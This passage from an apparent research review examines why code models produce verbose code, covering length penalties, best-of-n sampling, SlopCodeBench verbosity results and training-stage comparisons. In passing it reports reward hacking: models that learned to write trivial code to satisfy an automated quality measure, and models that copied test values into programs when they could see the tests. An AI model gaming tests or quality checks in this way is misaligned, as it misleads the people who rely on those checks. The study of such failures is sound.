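Output had already fallen from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 by the time the success rate peaked, so the earlier cut did no visible harm and probably helped, because fewer attempts ran out of time. The later cut removed turns that the model could have used for testing. One likely reason output kept shrinking is that the threshold depends on the other successful attempts. As they get shorter, the threshold falls, and the longest of them continue to lose points. A fixed allowance like FrogNano's does not tighten in this way.

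Deng and colleagues responded by switching the penalty on and off during training. The lengths in their study are those of the judge's reasoning and tests, and the judge's task was to break other people's programs. The drop from 62.3% to 59.1% is therefore a reason to be cautious about cutting reasoning, but it does not show what happens to a program when training makes it shorter.

A penalty on individual turns could affect code more directly. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) penalised coding agents for long turns, whether or not the final patch worked. The full penalty applied above 2,048 tokens. An agent that writes a file of several hundred lines in one turn would incur this penalty, but it could avoid the penalty by writing a shorter file or by writing the same file over several turns. Ruan and colleagues report how often the agents succeeded in training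 but not how much code they wrote.

### Training compared with choosing among samples

A developer can also get shorter code without training by asking a model for several programs and keeping the shortest one that passes the tests (best-of-n sampling). If the model writes the class version of `word_counts` half the time, four tries will include the short function 94% of the time. Any training method should be compared with this simple alternative.

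Kadam made such comparisons for code quality in general. He ran ten techniques on four models, giving each the same number of model calls as best-of-n. He chose among the samples with a ranking that relied heavily on an analyser, a program that searches code for likely faults and poor style. Training-time techniques clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of issues that analysers count. They had no clear advantage on measures that the ranking did not optimise, such as complexity and assessments by two automated judges.

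He then compared 66 published techniques on a single model, Gemma 4 31B. By the point estimates, 51 did better than a single attempt on the quality they targeted. But only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. Even if none of the 66 were better than best-of-n, one or two would be expected to pass that test by chance.

These results concern maintainability, efficiency and security, so they bear on length only indirectly. The experiment by Yin and colleagues allows a rough comparison for length itself. Before SFT and DPO, their seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, given five tries per problem, wrote a correct program shorter than the APPS solution for 11.4% of problems. After training, it did so for 18.2% with the same number of tries, so training improved on what sampling alone achieved. But the models they trained are small by current standards, and Kadam found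 that weaker models gain more from quality techniques, so stronger models may benefit less.

Among the techniques in Kadam's review with a reported gain in their target quality, nearly three in ten had no result for correctness, and in about another quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

In his own tests, almost every technique lowered correctness on HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, for the two models with the best initial scores. The largest loss, 9.94 points, came from repeatedly revising programs to satisfy an analyser, even though each revision had to pass the public tests. However, the models have probably seen HumanEval+ in training, so some of the loss may come from moving away from memorised solutions. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training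 ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

In Kadam's tests, increasing the number of samples in best-of-n lowered correctness on hidden tests for both Gemma models. The same could easily happen when choosing the shortest program. Suppose that 10% of the programs that pass the visible tests leave out something that the hidden tests check, and that these are always the shortest. A passing program chosen at random would be wrong 10% of the time, but the shortest of eight would be wrong 57% of the time.

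Kadam's review describes models trained by reinforcement learning that learned to write trivial code because it satisfied an automated measure of quality. An analyser reports few problems in a function that does almost nothing. A version of `word_counts` that always returns an empty dictionary is short, produces no warnings and passes a test on an empty text. If that were the only test, a gated length penalty would give the function the full reward.

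### What tests miss

Even with good tests, a length penalty discourages code that the tests rarely use. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, an optional check would add 20, the allowance is 100 and α is 0.1. Including the check lowers the reward by 0.1 × ln(1.2), or about 0.018, so it is worth including only if it raises the chance of passing by more than about 1.8 percentage points. If fewer than one in 55 problems of this kind tests the case that the check handles, training favours leaving it out. In real use, that case might be a missing file or a malicious input.

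Short code can also be worse code. This version of `word_counts` has three lines and returns the same counts as the eight-line function:

```python
def word_counts(t):
    w = t.lower().split()
    return {x: w.count(x) for x in w}
```

The three-line version searches the whole list again for every word in the text. A text of 10,000 words needs 100 million comparisons, while the eight-line function goes through the list once. Tests on short texts wouldn't reveal the difference in speed, and a length penalty would favour the slower version. A version that uses Python's standard library is also three lines long, but it is fast and easy to read.

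The choice of measure affects what training removes. A penalty on lines encourages a model to squeeze several statements into one, while a penalty on tokens also discourages comments. Yin and colleagues instead used cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. After SFT and DPO on pairs chosen this way, 97.6% of the largest Qwen model's correct programs were simpler than the APPS solution, up from 30.0%. Cyclomatic complexity ignores comments and the length of names. It would penalise the redundant check in the class version, but it would penalise a useful check just as much and an unnecessary class hardly at all.

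### A fair trial of shorter code

A fair trial would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with a gated penalty on only the program's length and one without. It would also include best-of-n sampling from the copy without the penalty. The researchers would report lines of code, comments, explanation and reasoning separately.

The length comparison would need to use only problems that both copies of the model solve. Otherwise, a copy that failed more of the hard problems, which tend to need longer programs, would seem more concise even if none of its programs had got shorter.

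To measure correctness, the trial would need hidden tests that played no part in training. These should cover error handling and include inputs large enough to expose slow algorithms. The trial would also need many problems, because detecting a drop from 80% to 78% with reasonable confidence takes about 6,300 per group, or fewer if both copies attempt the same ones. The 500 problems that Yin and colleagues used would be enough to detect only much larger drops.

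To test whether the shorter code is easier to work with, the researchers could ask programmers to fix a bug in a program or add a feature to it, without telling them which copy of the model wrote it. They could then record how long the programmers take and how many errors they introduce.

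## What code models in use show, and other causes of verbose code

When coding agents built programs step by step in a 2026 benchmark, an average of 44% of their lines were duplicates or matched a known wasteful pattern, compared with 19% in open-source projects. The benchmark tested finished products, so these figures alone can't show which part of the agents' training, if any, caused the difference.

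### Agents that extend their own programs

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later checkpoints add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests, and the specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

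The researchers wrote 137 rules that flag wasteful patterns, such as giving a name to a value that the program uses only once. They also looked for duplicated code, and combined the two in one score:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines of code

If a 100-line program has 25 flagged lines and 15 duplicated lines, and five lines are both, its verbosity is 0.35. The agents averaged 0.44, compared with 0.19 for 473 Python repositories ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. Only 18 of the repositories scored above the agents' average.

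The score measures a share of the code rather than its length, so if an agent added 100 useless lines that matched no rule and repeated nothing, that program's verbosity would fall from 0.35 to 0.175. The class version of `word_counts` repeats almost nothing, so its score would depend on whether the rules cover redundant comments and needless classes.

The comparison with people may also exaggerate the gap. Orlanski and colleagues designed the rules to catch waste in agents' code, so the rules may miss bad habits that are more common among people. The tasks also differed, since the baseline prompt told agents to satisfy the specification and do nothing more, whereas the maintainers of an established project have reasons to tidy it. Still, a gap this large probably isn't due only to the measure.

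Verbosity rose between the first and last checkpoints in 75.5% of the agents' attempts. Almost all of the increase came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the repeated logic into a shared function.

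Agents' verbosity grew by 0.0144 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.0022 between sampled commits (saved changes) in the repositories. These steps aren't equivalent, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature. The researchers sampled up to 30 commits per repository, so the difference between consecutive samples could be a small correction or months of work.

### What instructions changed

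Orlanski and colleagues also tried two other prompts. One listed verbose and over-engineered patterns to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The table shows the average verbosity, with the share of checkpoints at which the program passed every test in brackets:

| Model | Baseline prompt | Patterns to avoid | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.46 (11.2%) | 0.31 (11.2%) | 0.40 (8.2%) |
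| GPT 5.4 | 0.33 (10.7%) | 0.24 (9.2%) | 0.30 (9.7%) |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.32 (14.8%) | 0.21 (9.2%) | 0.25 (8.2%) |

Both prompts made the code less verbose from the start, but generally didn't slow the decline in quality at later checkpoints. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last when it was given the list of patterns. For GPT 5.5, the list cut the number of fully correct checkpoints from 29 to 18 out of 196. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

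The list of patterns probably had an advantage in this test because it warned agents about the kind of code that the rules penalise. When Kadam tested general instructions to write good code, a code analyser found more issues after a single attempt, and the code's complexity hardly changed.

A prompt can remove about a third of the verbosity, so much of it seems to be a default style rather than a limit on what the models can write. That style could come from preference training or from the code the models learned to imitate.

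*SlopCodeBench* can't separate these explanations because it includes no base models and no two versions of one model that differ in only one stage of training. Verbosity fell from 0.50 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.32 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.48 for Opus 4.7. The results don't link either trend to a particular change in training.

### "Shorter yet more complicated"

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on 1,164 Python problems. They concluded that models tend to write code that is "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions. Several of these models had already gone through preference training, so preference training does not always make programs longer than human ones.

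The published charts compare only correct programs on HumanEval+. Its reference solutions average 11.3 lines, which leaves little room for needless classes or repeated code. The models' code was only slightly more complex than the reference solutions. Claude 3's code was shorter and simpler, probably because it called library functions where the reference solution wrote out the steps.

Task size and the age of the models may each explain part of the difference in results, but neither can explain all of it, because newer models also write less code than people on large tasks. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents built whole codebases from scratch and generally wrote far fewer lines than the reference repositories contained, especially when those repositories were large. The size of an agent's codebase was not strongly related to whether it worked. Size depended more on the model family, with Claude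 models producing more of the largest codebases.

The studies' different measures also explain part of the apparent contradiction. If a person solves a task in 60 lines, 12 of them flagged or duplicated, and an agent solves it in 40 lines with 18 flagged or duplicated, the agent's program is a third shorter. But its verbosity, the share of lines flagged or duplicated, is 0.45 and the person's is 0.20, so both studies could be right about the same program.

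The programming language also matters. *PROBE* (2026) found that models' code was generally shorter and simpler than human solutions, except in Python. In *code_transformed* (2025), Python code from every model tested was more complex than human code, although it often scored as easier to maintain. Orlanski and colleagues tested only Python, so their results may not apply to languages such as Rust or Java. The choice of language can't explain why their results conflict with those of Dou and colleagues, who also used Python.

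The human baseline also differs between studies. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) found that models' solutions to programming puzzles were more concise than people's. In a study of creative programming, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people who used a language model wrote programs averaging 75.2 lines, significantly longer than those of people who worked without one. Their programs also worked more often, so some of the extra length was probably useful. Someone working without a model and with limited time may stop at a basic version, while an established repository contains features added over years.

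### Other explanations and their predictions

Verbose code has several possible causes, and more than one may operate at once. They make different predictions:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Length bias in preference training | Programs grow during preference training, and grow less if the reward is corrected for length |
| Imitation of tutorials and enterprise code | Models write verbose code before any reward training, and the amount varies with the examples they learned from |
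| RLVR that ignores length | Needless code survives training, but shrinks if the reward makes it costly |
| Insurance against hidden tests | Extra code consists mainly of checks, and models write fewer when they can see the tests |
| Building on earlier output | Verbosity rises with each extension, but not if clean code replaces the agent's own before each step |

A model that learns to predict code will also imitate its verbose habits. Tutorials explain every line, and large companies' code often has layers of classes that a small program doesn't need. Dou and colleagues suggest that imitation may explain why incorrect programs tended to have more comments than correct ones. In their account, solutions to hard problems in the training data carry more comments, so a model writes more comments on hard problems, which it is also more likely to get wrong. They also suggest that models may comment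 more when they are uncertain.

Models now learn partly from code that other models wrote, because developers often have a stronger model write the examples for supervised fine-tuning. If preference training made the stronger model verbose, the new model could copy that style even if its own reward had no length bias. Length bias would then be an indirect cause, and an experiment that changed only the new model's reward would not detect it.

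RLVR rewards code for passing tests, which gives both versions of `word_counts` the same reward. It can therefore explain why verbose code persists, but not why it would increase. GRPO's division by answer length could add tokens, but that is a flaw in one algorithm, not a result of testing programs.

Research on program speed supports the idea that training neglects qualities the reward leaves out. *RLPF* (2026) reports that a model trained only for correctness can learn to pass the tests while many of its programs remain slow. When the reward also counted speed, the model tended to write programs without unnecessary work.

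*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained to write fast programs tended to strip out class wrappers and unused interface structure, which slow a program down. Rewarding speed therefore removed some of the kind of code that makes the class version of `word_counts` long. However, part of the change may be a failure to follow the requested format, because some test systems need those wrappers and the researchers had left instruction-following examples out of the earlier fine-tuning of some models.

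If extra code isn't penalized, adding a check is worthwhile even if only one problem in a thousand tests it. Models had room to gain from this in 2024, when Dou and colleagues found that missing checks for unusual inputs accounted for 54.4% of the misunderstandings and logic errors on HumanEval+. Training on thorough hidden tests would reward a model for adding these checks, but the model might also add others that no test needs.

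*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) provides indirect support. Models that could see the tests adapted their code to them, often making it less reusable and maintainable, which the study calls "quick and dirty programming". This fits the prediction that visible tests lead to less general code, but such code isn't necessarily shorter, because some models copied values from the tests into their programs, which can add lines. A better experiment would compare how many input checks one model writes with the tests hidden and with the tests visible.

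The growth of duplication in *SlopCodeBench* fits the idea that agents patch their earlier code instead of reorganising it. A general preference for long code should already affect the first checkpoint, so it doesn't explain why verbosity keeps rising. It could still contribute if it also makes agents less likely to merge similar branches. Field data are weaker evidence, but they are consistent with more copying. Kadam cites an analysis by the company GitClear, which found that the share of copied lines rose over time while the share of moved lines fell, though he treats it as less reliable than research.

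Orlanski and colleagues deliberately made agents continue from their own code. Other researchers could test the effect of that code by giving half of the agents a clean reference solution before each checkpoint. If verbosity stopped rising for those agents, continuing from their own code would be the main reason for the growth. The verbosity at the first checkpoint would still need another explanation.

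### The same model at different stages of training

Comparing versions of one model is a more direct way to find out when verbose code appears. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base models with versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions. The models had to fill a gap in a program or complete an unfinished function. Two researchers then sorted samples of 50 failed outputs by the kind of failure. The table shows the share of failures that involved extra or redundant code:

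| Task | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, tuned | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, fill a gap | 10% | 48% | 42% | 94% |
| ClassEval, fill a gap | 2% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| SAFIM, fill a gap | 22% | 22% | 10% | 58% |
| ClassEval, complete a method | 6% | 48% | 34% | 98% |
| BigCodeBench, complete a function | 0% | 6% | 16% | 22% |

The share of failures with extra code rose in nine of the ten comparisons and stayed the same in the other. On the ClassEval methods, these failures also became more common among all outputs, so the rise there wasn't only due to other failures becoming rarer. The Qwen base model failed on 64% of the methods and the tuned model on 42%, so failures with extra code went from about 4% of all outputs to 20%. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives a rise from 18% to 41%.

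The pattern also appears outside the samples. When DeepSeek models of three sizes filled gaps in code, about 1% of the base models' outputs contained a function or class definition, compared with 13% to 17% of the tuned models' outputs. Most of these gaps need a line or a short block, so a new definition is usually unnecessary.

Much of this extra code appears because the model fails to stop in the right place. A tuned model may fill the gap and then continue with another function, or rewrite code that is already there. That makes the output longer, but it is a different problem from solving a whole task with more code than necessary. Chang and colleagues do not compare the lengths of correct programs.

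They describe the tuning as supervised fine-tuning. If that is all the developers did, the extra code appeared before any reward model could influence it, which favours imitation over length bias as the explanation. But developers often add preference training before releasing a tuned model, so the released versions aren't enough to determine the cause.

Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen base model and saved 12 versions during training. This training involved only imitation, so counting the lines in programs written by each version would show how much supervised fine-tuning alone changes code length. The published results for these versions concern accuracy.

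Other comparisons across stages have the same limitation. *ECCO* (2024) compared base and tuned versions of four models on an editing task. All four tuned versions wrote faster code than their base versions, but three wrote correct code less often. Tuning can change properties of code other than correctness, but the speed of code does not indicate its length.

No study seems to have counted the lines of code that one model writes after each stage of fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. Without that comparison, researchers can't say whether preference training increases, preserves or reduces verbosity in code.

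### Whether longer reasoning produces longer code

Kadam knew of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. His review covers research up to October 2026 but selects studies of techniques for improving code, so it could have left out a study of causes.

Other recent work has not filled the gap. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning short at different points, has the model write a program from the partial reasoning, and tests the program. This design would suit the question well if the researchers also compared program lengths, but they aim to find how much reasoning a correct solution needs. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) examines cases in which reasoning uses up the space available for output. In these cases, longer reasoning could shorten the code simply by leaving too little room for it.

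*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) ran o3-mini on 100 programming tasks at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The setting made little difference to whether the solutions were correct. If more reasoning also made programs longer, the added code would have brought little benefit on these tasks.

The clearest separate counts of reasoning and answer tokens come from *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026). Three Claude models created animated explanations in two ways, by writing ordinary web code or by filling in a more compact specification. The table shows the median change per task when they used the specification:

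| Model | Answer tokens | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | −875 | about +350 |
| Sonnet | −680 | +870 |
| Haiku | −1,180 | +2,350 |

The reasoning got longer while the answers got shorter, so the two lengths don't always rise together. But the format probably caused both changes, since a compact, less familiar notation may take more planning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how extra reasoning would affect programs if the format stayed the same, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

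Reasoning can also replace comments. In *Comments as Natural Logic Pivots* (2024), prompts that made a model work through the steps before writing code led to fewer comment lines. A model without a separate place to reason may reason in comments instead. If so, longer reasoning could make the program shorter, at least when comments count toward its length.

On the current *SlopCodeBench* leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, GPT-6 Astra has a verbosity score of 0.158 at its highest reasoning effort and 0.229 at medium effort, although the higher setting cost almost three times as much per checkpoint. If more reasoning made code more verbose, one would expect the opposite. But the two runs used different versions of OpenAI's coding tool, and the leaderboard's scores don't appear to follow the formula in the original paper. The scores also measure a share of the code, so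 Astra could have written more lines at the higher setting and still received the lower score.
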